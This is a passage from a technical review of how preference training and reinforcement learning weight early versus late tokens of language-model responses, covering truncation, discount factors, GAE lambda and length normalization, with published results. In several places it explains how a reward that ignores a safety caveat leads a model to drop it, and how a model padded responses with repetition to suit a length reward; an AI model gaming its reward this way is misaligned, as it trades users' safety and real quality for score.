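Setting $a = 0$ gives the earlier checkpoint, and $a = 1$ gives the tuned model. For 1,000 instructions, the researchers measured the score from a separate reward model and the total KL divergence from the earlier checkpoint. Both switching methods scored higher than blending at the same divergence. The divergence between the two models was largest at the start of a response, as Shao and colleagues found with other models.

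This shows that a good opening raises the score of the rest of the response, even when an untuned model writes that part. It doesn't show how much a better ending would matter. If DPO hardly changed how the model ends its responses, letting the untuned model write the ending loses little, however much endings matter to readers. Qi and colleagues did not test having the tuned model write only the ending.

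### Why a predictive opening does not make the ending worthless

A reward model could predict a labeler's preferences well from only the first half of each response, even when those preferences also depend on the second half. Suppose the labeler's choice depends equally on the quality of each half, and both qualities are normally distributed. If they are unrelated, the preferred response has the better first half in 75% of pairs. If they have a correlation of 0.6, because a careful writer tends to be careful throughout, the figure is 85%.

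In this toy example a perfect judge would still gain by reading on. Qi and colleagues found signs of such a gain when they used the implicit reward of a DPO-trained model to predict labels from partial responses. The predictions were already fairly good early on, but they kept improving with more text. A small reward model that misjudges a quarter of RewardBench's pairs may be too weak to turn this extra information into a higher total score.

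The correlation between openings and endings also depends on who wrote the training responses. Training on openings teaches a model to write the openings people prefer, and its endings improve only as far as they depend on those openings. For example, a good opening paragraph about ice and bandages does little to make a closing warning about blood thinners more likely. To detect this problem, a benchmark would need pairs of responses that differ only at the end, but Qi and colleagues didn't test their models on such pairs.

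They also don't recommend truncation as a cure for misalignment, warning that training on truncated responses is "shallow alignment which only improves the performance on metrics" and may move models further from what people value. They think the results expose a weakness of current preference training, which should consider whole responses.

### Cutting only the longer response

*Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a milder truncation, called POET, that keeps more of the preference information in each pair. It shortens the longer response to the length of the shorter one. With DPO, this is the same as LD-DPO at α = 0.

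POET raised DPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by about 12 points on two models with only basic instruction tuning. The results were mixed on two stronger chat models. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the length-controlled win rate rose from 65.9% to 70.4%, but the raw win rate fell from 63.3% to 58.2% and the Arena-Hard score fell from 36.3% to 29.1%. Gemma 2 9B gained 1.3 points in length-controlled win rate but lost 3.9 in raw win rate. Llama's answers became 19% shorter and Gemma's 13% shorter. The lower raw scores may reflect the judge's bias toward longer answers, lost content or both.

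Xiao and colleagues also tested more directly how much openings matter. They cut 1,000 pairs of UltraFeedback responses at various points, had a model finish each opening several times, and scored the results with a reward model. The score gap between preferred and rejected openings appeared early and then grew more and more slowly. This is better evidence than a correlation because it measures how an opening affects the finished response. But the curve is an average, so a few pairs whose endings decided the preference would barely affect it.

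Their theorem has a similar gap. It proves that training on equal-length openings leads to the same optimal model as training on whole responses, provided that the labels rank each opening by how good the response would be if the best possible model finished it. POET instead reuses the labels for whole responses. To see how often this matters, Xiao and colleagues had a model complete the shortened response, then compared the result with the other response, which was shorter and had not been cut. The original ranking held in 91.4% to 98.5% of cases, depending on the models and data. Because the model wrote a new ending, this shows that the opening could still lead to a response of the same rank, but not that the deleted ending was dispensable.

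### Final answers after training on openings

In mathematics, the final answer is late content that can be checked more directly, because it is either right or wrong. Ji, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The First Few Tokens Are All You Need*, trained models to imitate the first 8 to 128 tokens of their own solutions, without checking whether the solutions were correct. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B then solved 50.0% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a hard school competition, up from 40.0%. Training on whole solutions lowered its score to 36.7%. The test has only 30 problems, so the gain is three more correct answers and the loss is one fewer.

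The whole solutions were also unchecked, so this baseline included training on wrong final answers. When Ji and colleagues trained only on whole solutions with correct answers, two of three models had almost the same average accuracy across four benchmarks as when trained on openings. The third averaged 57.2%, compared with 58.7% when trained on openings. Their method also includes whole solutions for 10% of the questions (30% for a small dataset) so that models keep writing complete responses. Accuracy was best at about 10%.

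In these solutions, the earliest tokens barely predict whether the answer will be right. Ji and colleagues restarted correct and incorrect solutions from different points, 32 times each. After four tokens, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached the right answer in 85.7% of restarts from correct solutions and 86.1% from incorrect ones. A clear gap appeared only at later restart points. Training on openings must therefore help for another reason, perhaps by making the model set up problems more consistently.

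Reinforcement learning can reward a response for its final answer and still update only the opening. *BPPO* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a version of GRPO that updates only the first $n$ tokens, where $n$ is half the average response length. Shorter responses receive updates on every token, including the answer. With eight responses per group, a small Qwen model rose from 23.6% on GSM8K to 75.8% with this version and 75.7% with ordinary GRPO. On MATH, a Llama model reached 44.9% and 45.3%, respectively. These are averages of three runs with standard deviations of about half a point or less, so the differences are within the noise. Evidently, better reasoning can improve answers a great deal even when the answers themselves receive few direct updates.

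*PS-PPO* (2026) cuts the update at random points instead of a fixed one, because later tokens may still matter when a model corrects itself.

Other methods shorten the reasoning but still train the model on correct answers. In *Long-Chain Reasoning Distillation via Adaptive Prefix Alignment*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a student model judge how much of a stronger model's solution it needed, then finish the solution itself. They trained only on completions with the right answer. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct averaged 39.6% accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks with this method, compared with 36.0% after training on full solutions and 37.3% with the method of Ji and colleagues.

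In *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing* (2026), Goncharov, Vyazhev and colleagues added 256 bare answers, each a single token, to every 1,024 reasoning examples. With randomly chosen questions, average accuracy on a multiple-choice test was 55.1%, against 52.5% for their best baseline without bare answers. The two procedures also differed in how they sampled questions, so the bare answers may not explain the whole gain. The researchers also found a slight advantage in keeping the beginning of overlong reasoning instead of its middle or end, but only 7.7% of the examples were long enough for the choice to matter.

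### Distillation on the first part of a response

In on-policy distillation, a student model generates a response and a stronger teacher model provides feedback on every token. Training doesn't need a final answer, so the response can be cut short. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on only the first 2,048 tokens of each response. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 5.2% to 39.2%. Training on responses of up to 16,384 tokens raised it to 44.2%, but the shorter responses took only about a tenth of the computation.

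*Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?* (Zhang, Chai and colleagues, 2026) trained student models on only the first 10% of the maximum response length, or about 1,500 tokens. One student model averaged 74.1% accuracy on three competition sets, compared with 73.0% when trained on full responses. Another averaged 53.3%, compared with 54.8% for full responses.

Both groups also trained on later parts alone, with different results. Zhang, Yang and colleagues compared windows of 1,024 tokens. After 30 training steps, AIME 2024 accuracy was highest with the first window (34.8%) and second highest with the last (23.8%), while the three windows between tokens 1,024 and 4,096 gave 15.8% to 22.5%. Zhang, Chai and colleagues found that later segments were less useful than earlier ones, and that some left the student worse than before training. They also found that the teacher and student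 diverged more toward the end of a response, and suggest that the teacher gives poor feedback on text it would never have written. If so, training on late tokens works poorly here because the feedback is unreliable, and the results are little evidence of how much those tokens matter to a reader.

The clearest failure came in a small simulated control task, in which a model had to steer around an obstacle to reach a target. The model succeeded 100% of the time when trained on all 50 steps, 93% when trained on the first 25% of them, and never when trained on the first 20%. Zhang, Chai and colleagues explain that the model could learn the initial direction without learning the later maneuver around the obstacle. They conclude that truncation works when the opening already contains the behavior to be learned, such as a style of reasoning, and can fail when later stages require different behavior.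 By that reasoning, truncation is fairly unlikely to harm a final answer that follows from earlier steps, but more likely to harm a caveat that introduces a new consideration.

Language models can also lose abilities this way. When Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on only the first 256 tokens of its responses, its accuracy on MATH500, a mathematics benchmark, rose from 20.1% to 50.0%. But its accuracy fell from 11.2% to 1.0% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and from 9.1% to 1.5% on the broader MMLU-Pro. In a run on the first 1,024 tokens, the small model's mismatch with the teacher grew toward the end of its responses, while the 8-billion-parameter model's shrank. The researchers suggest that a small model may lose some of its ability to continue a response as it gets better at starting one.

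They also warn that training only on openings may neglect safety refusals, calibration and self-correction when these come late in a response, though they didn't measure any of the three. To address this, they lengthen the trained part by 256 tokens at each step until it covers nearly the whole response. This scored within two points of full training on all five benchmarks, with less than half the computation.

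## Discounting the final reward in reinforcement learning

Truncation and D2PO's decay both reduce the weight on the end of a response. In reinforcement learning, a discount factor (γ) below 1 can instead reduce the weight on the beginning. It shrinks a reward more the further away it is, and when the only reward arrives with the last token, the first tokens are farthest from it. Few developers set γ below 1 for language models, but those who did have learned something about how such weights affect final answers.

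### Three sets of weights from the same γ

Number the tokens of a response from 0 to $T-1$, and let a single reward $R$ arrive with the last one. The discounted objective is then the expected value of $\gamma^{T-1}R$. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, give the general formula for its exact gradient, which for a terminal reward becomes

$$\nabla_\theta J_\gamma = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t}\,\gamma^{T-1-t} R \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

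The factor $\gamma^{T-1-t}$ discounts the reward by its distance from token $t$, and the outer factor $\gamma^t$ discounts the token by its distance from the start. Their product is $\gamma^{T-1}$ at every position, so the exact gradient weights all tokens of a response equally.

Common implementations drop the outer $\gamma^t$, leaving a weight of $\gamma^{T-1-t}$, which grows along the response and reaches 1 at the last token. D2PO's weights, $\gamma^t$, decrease along the response instead. For the 400-token ankle answer at γ = 0.99, the weights are as follows.

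| Method | First token | Last token | Caveat's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discount | 1 | 1 | 7.5% |
| Exact discounted gradient, $\gamma^{T-1}$ | 0.018 | 0.018 | 7.5% |
| Common update, $\gamma^{T-1-t}$ | 0.018 | 1 | 26.5% |
| Decay in a preference loss, $\gamma^t$ | 1 | 0.018 | 0.64% |

The value of γ alone therefore doesn't reveal which end of a response a method favors.

Training can discourage late content even when late tokens have large weights. As Yang and colleagues point out, a discounted terminal reward is smaller for longer responses, which creates an implicit preference for short ones. In the earlier example, the model after token 370 either adds the caveat and expects a score of 0.8 or stops and expects 0.5. The caveat delays the reward by 30 tokens. At γ = 0.99, this reduces 0.8 to 0.59, which is still more than 0.5, so training favors the caveat. At γ = 0.98,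 it reduces 0.8 to 0.44, and training teaches the model to stop. The two choices have equal value at about γ = 0.984.

The outer factor changes only the size of the update, not this comparison. At γ = 0.99, the exact gradient multiplies the update at this decision by $\gamma^{370}$, or about 0.024. The common update omits this factor, so it pushes the model about 41 times as strongly toward whichever choice has the higher discounted score, whether that is writing the caveat or omitting it.

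### The missing outer factor

*Bias in Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Thomas, 2014) showed that several popular reinforcement learning methods, which had been presented as following the discounted gradient without bias, lacked the outer factor. In a small test, an agent moves from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and must use the same average action throughout. It earns more at each step the closer its action is to its current position. Without discounting, the best average is 0.5. With γ = 0.995 or γ = 0.5, early steps matter more, so the best average is lower. Methods with the outer factor found the lower value, while the usual versions without it stayed near 0.5.

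Thomas nevertheless considered the corrected methods impractical, because the outer factor soon makes updates from late steps negligible, which wastes most of the data. With a terminal reward, the exact gradient multiplies every token's update by the same small factor, about $3.5 \times 10^{-18}$ for a 4,000-token solution at γ = 0.99. The common update would still train the last few hundred tokens.

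Dropping the factor has a theoretical cost. Nota and Thomas proved that, for any γ below 1, the common update is in some tasks not the gradient of any objective at all. Their example works like a two-token response that earns a reward of 1 only if both tokens are right. Let the probabilities of the right tokens be $\sigma(\theta_1)$ and $\sigma(\theta_2)$. The common update is then

$$F_1 = \gamma\,\sigma'(\theta_1)\,\sigma(\theta_2), \qquad F_2 = \sigma(\theta_1)\,\sigma'(\theta_2)$$

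No single objective has $F_1$ and $F_2$ as its partial derivatives. If one did, $F_1$ would change with $\theta_2$ at the same rate as $F_2$ changes with $\theta_1$, but the two rates differ by a factor of γ. Both parts of the update still make the right tokens more likely, so the flaw does no obvious harm in this case.

In another example from Nota and Thomas, an agent must follow the same policy at every step. One action leads to rewards of +1, −2 and +100, and the other to −1, +2 and −100. With γ = 0, each decision counts only its immediate reward. The common update adds these up, and because the −2 outweighs the +1, the agent learns the action that loses 99 in total. Nota and Thomas say that similar examples exist for γ = 0.99 in longer tasks. The example rules out a general guarantee for the common update, but it doesn't predict how a language model with one terminal reward would behave,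 because such a model doesn't face conflicting rewards along the way.

They also reviewed the eight policy gradient algorithms in a popular software library, including PPO. All eight omitted the outer factor, and only one of the eight papers acknowledged this. Their theorem does not cover PPO's complete update, which has clipping and other modifications. They also leave open why methods without the factor work so well in practice.

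The common update may omit $\gamma^t$ partly because few people want the discounted objective. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats this update as a biased approximation to the gradient of the undiscounted objective. *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Zhang, Laroche and colleagues, 2022) also considers the undiscounted objective, and explains the discount as a trade-off involving bias, variance and how easily a model can represent the values. *Correcting discount-factor mismatch in on-policy policy gradient methods* (2023) notes that restoring $\gamma^t$ can give worse results than leaving it out.

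This interpretation suits language models, since developers usually care whether an answer is right, not how many tokens came before it. Compared with the undiscounted gradient, the common update gives nearly the right weight to the last tokens and far too little to the first ones.

### How far back λ carries the final reward

With γ = 1, PPO can still weaken the connection between a final reward and early tokens, through the GAE parameter λ. Generalized advantage estimation computes the advantage of token $t$ as

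$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-1-t} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at token $t$, $V(s_t)$ is the value function's prediction of the final score from the text before that token, and the prediction after the end of the response is 0. With a terminal reward, each $\delta$ except the last is the change in predicted score caused by one token, and only the last $\delta$ includes the actual reward.

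The advantage of token $t$ therefore includes the actual reward multiplied by $\lambda^{T-1-t}$. At λ = 0.95, a common default, this factor halves about every 13.5 tokens and is 0.006 at 100 tokens before the last one. In the ankle answer, it is 0.23 at the first token of the caveat and about a billionth at the first token of the response. At λ = 1, the factor does not decay, the intermediate predictions cancel, and the advantage is the final score minus the prediction at token $t$.

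Early tokens can still get a useful training signal when the factor is small, because the value function can provide it. Suppose a step early in a long solution raises the chance of a correct answer from 30% to 60%. An accurate value function's estimate rises immediately, so the step gets an advantage of about 0.3 however many thousands of tokens follow. Later changes in the estimate average zero, so λ affects only how much noise they add.

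If the value function is uninformative and predicts the same score at every position, λ acts as a position weight. Every $\delta$ but the last is zero, so the advantages are proportional to $\lambda^{T-1-t}$. At λ = 0.95, the caveat at the end of the ankle answer would get 79% of the total weight, and PPO would train most of the earlier tokens very little.

### Repairing the value model

λ also matters when training the value function. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, studied PPO on mathematics problems that need long reasoning. In their experiments, the model's responses became much shorter soon after training began, and its accuracy fell. They found two faults in the value model, the network that serves as the value function.

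The value model is often biased from the start because developers initialize it from a reward model, which was trained only to score finished responses and tends to score unfinished ones lower. Its predictions therefore rise as the response grows, even if the reasoning is no better than expected. Each rise adds to the advantage of the token that caused it and of the tokens before it, so earlier tokens accumulate more of these rises. Yuan and colleagues measured a strong correlation between a token's position and its advantage, and they attribute the shrinking responses to this bias.

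The other fault develops during training. PPO usually computes the value model's targets with the same λ as the advantages. At λ = 0.95, the final reward has almost no direct effect on the targets for early positions, which depend on the value model's own predictions at later positions. Any errors in those predictions carry over into the new targets.

Their method, VC-PPO, addresses both. Before reinforcement learning starts, they freeze the language model, let it generate responses, and train the value model to predict the actual final scores. During reinforcement learning, they use λ = 1 for the value model's targets and a lower λ, such as 0.95, for the advantages that update the language model. The value model then learns directly from final rewards at every position, while the language model's updates stay less noisy.

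Yuan and colleagues report that VC-PPO raised accuracy on AIME from 5.6% to 49.0% with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, but the two figures come from different context limits. Plain PPO scored 5.6% with a limit of 8,000 tokens. VC-PPO scored 41.9% under the same limit, which is still a very large improvement. The 49.0% result (48.8% in the paper's table) used a limit of 16,000 tokens, with which GRPO scored 38.9%.

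The experiments are weaker evidence about which λ caused the trouble. Without separate λ settings for the two models, AIME accuracy was 29.4%. But a run with λ = 1 for both models has the same AIME accuracy and matches on two of the three other scores, so the paper is probably reporting one run twice. In that case, the lower score comes from noisy updates to the language model, not from a final reward that decays before it reaches the value model's early targets. When the researchers varied the language model's λ and kept the value model's at 1, accuracy was 34.3% at λ = 0.9, 41.3% at 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1. The worst of the four results came from λ = 1, which carries the actual reward at full strength to every token. That makes sense if a trained value model was already giving early tokens useful credit.

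The same laboratory, ByteDance Seed, developed the method further. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, argue that a fixed λ of 0.95 is unsuitable for very long responses, because the advantages then depend almost entirely on predictions that may be biased. They instead set

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha\, l}$$

for the language model's updates, where $l$ is the length of the response and α = 0.05. For a 400-token response this gives exactly 0.95, and for one of 8,000 tokens it gives 0.9975. The direct effect of the reward falls to about 37% over the last 5% of the response, whatever its length. That is 20 tokens in the short response and 400 in the long one. At the first token it is still only about two billionths, so the value model must carry the signal to the beginning here as well.

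With all its changes, *VAPO* reached 60% on AIME 2024, and three repeated runs peaked at 60 to 61%. It scored 45% with a fixed λ, 33% without separate settings for the two models, and 11% without the initial training of the value model. Plain PPO scored 5%, and its responses became much shorter, giving answers without reasoning first.

### What a low γ did to long reasoning

An experiment with γ itself supports the same conclusion. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had already learned from a stronger model to write long solutions. They used PPO with λ = 1 and gave each type of reward its own discount factor. The reward for correctness came at the end of the response, and the penalty for repetition applied at the repeated tokens. Their advantage formula has no outer $\gamma^t$, so a lower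 γ for correctness reduces the weight on early reasoning but leaves the final answer at full weight.

The table shows accuracy in percent for different discount factors for correctness, with the discount factor for repetition kept at 0.99. TheoremQA covers university-level mathematics, science, engineering and finance.

| γ for correctness | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
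| Before reinforcement learning | 50.4 | 3.5 | 20.6 | 32.4 |
| 1 | 57.8 | 3.8 | 24.5 | 33.3 |
| 0.999 | 55.2 | 1.7 | 18.5 | 32.0 |
| 0.99 | 47.9 | 0.2 | 15.6 | 25.5 |

Reinforcement learning made the model worse on all four tests at γ = 0.99, and on three of them even at γ = 0.999. This small difference in γ greatly changes the weight of early tokens. A reasoning step 1,000 tokens before the end has a weight of 0.37 at γ = 0.999 and 0.00004 at γ = 0.99.

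With a lower γ, the model also wrote "alternatively" more often, which Yeo and colleagues used as a rough measure of how often it switched to a new approach. In an extract from the run with γ = 0.99, the model considers an equation, proposes a way to solve it, calls this complicated, and looks for something better, without carrying any of its ideas through. The researchers suggest that only a few tokens before the correct answer received much reward, so training undervalued the intermediate steps.

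Another possible cause is that discounting also weakens the correctness reward's penalties for wrong answers and for running out of space. At γ = 0.99, a penalty thousands of tokens away has no practical effect on the current step. A model that keeps starting over postpones its answer, and the discounted penalty for a wrong answer shrinks the longer the model postpones it. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from the undervaluing of useful steps.

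Discounting the repetition penalty did less harm than discounting the correctness reward. With γ = 1 for correctness, lowering the repetition penalty's γ from 1 to 0.999 raised accuracy from 55.7% to 58.0% on MATH-500 and from 34.5% to 36.5% on MMLU-Pro, but lowered it from 5.0% to 4.6% on AIME. The penalty applies where the repetition occurs, so it doesn't need to affect tokens thousands of positions earlier. A final answer can depend on a much earlier step, so discounting the correctness reward is harmful when it leaves that step with little credit.

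### Discounting to shorten reasoning

So far, the preference for short responses has been a side effect. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) used it deliberately to make models reach correct answers in fewer tokens. They argue that a discount can do this without reducing accuracy if γ is close enough to 1.

The argument uses a concept from the mathematician David Blackwell. A policy, here a way of answering, is Blackwell optimal if it is the best available one for every γ sufficiently close to 1. Suppose a checker gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. If a policy succeeds with probability $p$ and its successful responses have an average length of $L$, its discounted value is approximately

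$$J_\gamma \approx p\,\big(1 - (1-\gamma)(L-1)\big)$$

The error in this approximation is proportional to $(1-\gamma)^2$, so it shrinks faster than the length term as γ approaches 1. In the limit, a difference in accuracy outweighs any difference in length, so a Blackwell-optimal policy has the highest accuracy available and, among policies with that accuracy, the shortest successful responses. Ayoub and colleagues prove that such policies exist whenever the set of policies is finite.

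How close γ must be to 1 depends on the policies being compared. For example, one policy might be right 80% of the time using 400 tokens, and another 76% of the time using 300 tokens. At γ = 0.9999, the more accurate policy has the higher discounted value, 0.77 to 0.74. At γ = 0.999, the policy with shorter responses does, 0.56 to 0.54. The two values are equal at a γ of about 0.9995. The paper also derives a general bound on the required γ, but the bound depends on the number of possible token sequences, which makes it far too close to 1 to help choose γ for a language model.

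The theorem's guarantee covers only what the reward measures, so it does not protect content that the checker ignores. If the checker scores only the ibuprofen dose in the ankle answer, the versions with and without the caveat score as equally accurate. The caveat then only delays the reward, so omitting it is better for every γ below 1, and the Blackwell-optimal policy leaves it out.

In their experiments, Ayoub and colleagues used GRPO with the reward

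$$R = \gamma^{K} r_{\text{correct}} + r_{\text{format}}$$

where $K$ is the number of reasoning tokens. One score covers the whole response, so every token gets the same advantage, as in the exact discounted gradient. The format reward, for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right tags, has no discount. Because a model under this pressure can learn to stop early and forget how to reason, the researchers also added a penalty for moving away from a recent copy of the model.

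GRPO usually divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which complicates the argument about γ near 1. Suppose four responses to a problem are all correct and have 100, 200, 300 and 400 reasoning tokens. Without a discount, their advantages are all zero. With γ = 0.9999, the rewards differ by only about 1% from one response to the next, but after the division the shortest response has an advantage of about 1.3 and the longest about −1.3. Moving γ still closer to 1 would hardly change these advantages. On problems that a model always solves, even a very mild discount therefore strongly favors shorter responses.

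The table compares accuracy and average response length in tokens with and without the discount. The researchers trained the two larger models, Phi-4 and Qwen2.5 14B, on a separate set of mathematics problems.

| Model | Test | Accuracy, γ = 1 (%) | Accuracy, γ < 1 (%) | Length, γ = 1 | Length, γ < 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.1 | 91.1 | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.9 | 81.1 | 125 | 109 |
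| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.8 | 64.6 | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.5 | 24.8 | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4 | AMC 2023 | 51.0 | 61.0 | 1,134 | 716 |
| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.0 | 19.3 | 1,264 | 800 |
| Phi-4 | Minerva | 28.5 | 29.9 | 554 | 318 |
| Phi-4 | Olympiad | 36.9 | 35.7 | 1,060 | 708 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AMC 2023 | 50.0 | 59.5 | 737 | 582 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AIME 2025 | 10.0 | 10.7 | 891 | 700 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Minerva | 27.2 | 27.4 | 522 | 437 |
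| Qwen2.5 14B | Olympiad | 35.1 | 34.8 | 798 | 684 |

Responses became 13% to 43% shorter, and accuracy never fell by more than 1.3 points. The results on GSM8K and MATH are the most reliable because they average three training runs with ten evaluations each.

Accuracy held up partly because of how the researchers chose the runs. They tried several values of γ, kept those whose accuracy on the training problems was at least as high as without a discount, and reported the one with the shortest responses in the table. The table therefore shows that a careful search can find a harmless discount, not that discounts are harmless in general. In a separate series of runs with a small Qwen3 model, a lower γ reliably shortened responses but could reduce accuracy.

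The shorter responses in the discounted runs gave the model fewer tokens to learn from, so where this mattered the researchers adjusted the number of responses per problem to make the token totals comparable. The comparison is fair for equal token budgets, but a discounted model may have seen more attempts at each problem.

### Why the final answer is exempt from the discount

The exponent $K$ counts only the tokens inside the reasoning tags. Ayoub and colleagues first applied the discount to the whole response, and accuracy on GSM8K fell by about 0.5% to 1.0%. The model occasionally dropped the formatting tags that the checker needs to find the answer, or wrote an answer that was too short, for example by leaving zeros off a long whole number. They therefore exempted the tags and the final answer from the discount.

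Both errors damage late content, and neither results from a low position weight. The final answer had the same weight and the same penalty per token as the rest of the response, but an answer that consists of one number has little that can be cut. The loss is small, and the paper reports it in one sentence, without a table or a count of the two kinds of error.

The loss is still surprising, because leaving off a zero saves only about one token and forfeits the whole reward for correctness. No sensible γ makes that worthwhile. A plausible explanation is that the model learned a general habit of brevity during training. Among correct responses, GRPO reinforces every token of the shorter ones, including any terse endings, and the habit may carry over to answers that cannot be any shorter.

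If a checked answer can suffer in this way, an unchecked caveat is probably more vulnerable, since omitting it doesn't reduce the reward. The exemption would remove the penalty for a caveat in the answer section, but it would not give the model a reason to write one. A correction inside the reasoning is not exempt. It adds to $K$ like any other reasoning, so it increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer enough to offset its length.

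## Length averaging and length limits during training

A discounted reward makes a long response worth less than a short one. The original GRPO loss can have a similar effect without any discount, because it averages over the tokens of each response before it averages over responses. Every response gets the same total weight, so each token in a response of $T$ tokens gets $1/T$ of that weight. A token in an 8,000-token response therefore counts a twentieth as much as a token in a 400-token response.

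The weights within a response stay equal, but only long responses have late positions. Among the responses that reach position $t$, the average weight of the token there is

$$\bar{w}(t) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{T} \;\Big|\; T \ge t\Big]$$

This average never exceeds $1/t$. It also never rises with $t$, because the shortest responses end first and they have the largest weights. Suppose half of all responses have 400 tokens and half have 8,000. The average weight is about 1/762 up to position 400 and 1/8,000 after that, roughly a tenfold drop.

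Late positions also contribute less because fewer responses reach them. In *GTPO and GRPO-S*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) account for this when they give a bonus to uncertain tokens in correct responses. They scale the bonus at each position by the number of correct responses that reach it, which keeps the average bonus per token the same throughout the response.

### Short correct responses and long wrong ones

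Leave aside clipping and the division by the standard deviation, and treat the group's mean score $b$ as fixed. GRPO's average update is then the gradient of

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{R - b}{T}\Big]$$

so dividing the loss by length amounts to dividing the score, measured from the group's mean, by length. If half the responses to a problem are correct, a correct response is worth 0.00125 at 400 tokens and about 0.00006 at 8,000. A wrong response costs 0.00125 at 400 tokens and only about 0.00006 at 8,000. Training thus favors correct responses that are short and wrong responses that are long, as Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, pointed out.

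The effect is small for the ankle answer. Suppose the 370-token version without the caveat and the 400-token version with it both score 1 in a group whose mean is 0.5. Each token in the shorter version then gets 8% more weight, so training slightly favors omitting the caveat. If both versions score below the mean, training slightly favors including it.

The formula predicts that wrong responses will lengthen relative to correct ones. It does not imply that responses get longer on average. GRPO's advantages add up to zero within a group, so if correct and wrong responses are equally long, lengthening all of them by the same proportion changes nothing.

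Liu and colleagues tested this with Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which divides by a constant, such as the maximum length, instead of by each response's own length. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on MATH questions with both methods. Under GRPO, responses kept growing after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO curbed that growth with about the same accuracy, and its wrong answers on five benchmarks were substantially shorter. These results fit the prediction, but Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to the change in length normalization. The researchers also found the division by response length in all five open-source PPO implementations they checked, although PPO's published formula doesn't contain it.

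Other evidence suggests that the bias is modest. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a fine-tuning method similar to GRPO produced longer outputs when trained on both correct and wrong responses than when trained only on correct ones. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the two pressures roughly balance in GRPO, and that the bias matters more in GSPO, a variant that clips whole responses and therefore many more tokens. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on only correct responses with training on only wrong ones, and found the same performance trends with and without the length division.

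Length division can't be the only reason responses grow, either. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) tracked questions that a model already solved every time. When every response in a group is correct, all the advantages are zero, so the group provides no training signal for GRPO. Responses to these questions still grew during training, so the increase must have spread from other questions.

Yeo and colleagues deliberately built the same two preferences into a reward. It was higher for short correct solutions than for long correct ones, and it penalized short wrong solutions more than long wrong ones so that the model would keep thinking when it was unsure. This stabilized response length and improved accuracy. With enough training, however, the model began to lengthen its responses to hard questions by repeating itself rather than by reasoning more, and the researchers had to add a repetition penalty.

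### Averaging over all tokens

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance Seed and two universities, sums the loss over all tokens in a group of responses and divides by the total number of tokens. The table compares the three losses for a group with one 400-token response and one 8,000-token response, omitting the advantage terms.

| Loss | Weight per token, short response | Weight per token, long response | Long response's share of the total |
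|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1/800 | 1/16,000 | 50% |
| Dr. GRPO, dividing by 8,000 | 1/16,000 | 1/16,000 | 95% |
| DAPO | 1/8,400 | 1/8,400 | 95% |

Under Dr. GRPO and DAPO, a long correct response gets 20 times as much total reinforcement as a short correct one with the same advantage, and a long wrong response gets 20 times as much total punishment. In DAPO's formula, each token still counts less on a prompt that elicits long responses, because the denominator includes more tokens. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, average over the whole training batch, which removes this difference between prompts within a batch.

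*DAPO* argues that a model trained with GRPO learns too little from good long solutions and is penalized too weakly for gibberish and repetition in bad ones, so it proposes averaging over tokens instead. Adding this after three other changes raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's accuracy on AIME 2024 only from 41% to 42%, although the paper also reports steadier training and healthier growth in response length.

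*Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) found that the better averaging method depends on the model. For the base version of Qwen3 8B, averaging over all tokens gave faster learning and higher accuracy. For the instruction-tuned version, GRPO's averaging within each response did better on most datasets. Giving late tokens in long responses the same weight as other tokens therefore does not always improve accuracy on mathematics.

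### When a response runs out of room

A length limit removes late tokens from training, whereas length division only reduces their weight. If training stops every response at 8,000 tokens, the model never writes token 8,001, so no scoring rule can give that token any credit. The scoring rule still determines how much credit the first 8,000 tokens get.

In a group of four responses, two might be correct, one wrong, and one cut off by the length limit before it gives an answer. Under the usual rule, the unfinished response scores zero, so the scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the unfinished response has an advantage of −1 at every token. Training then makes its valid early steps less likely, along with any rambling that made it too long.

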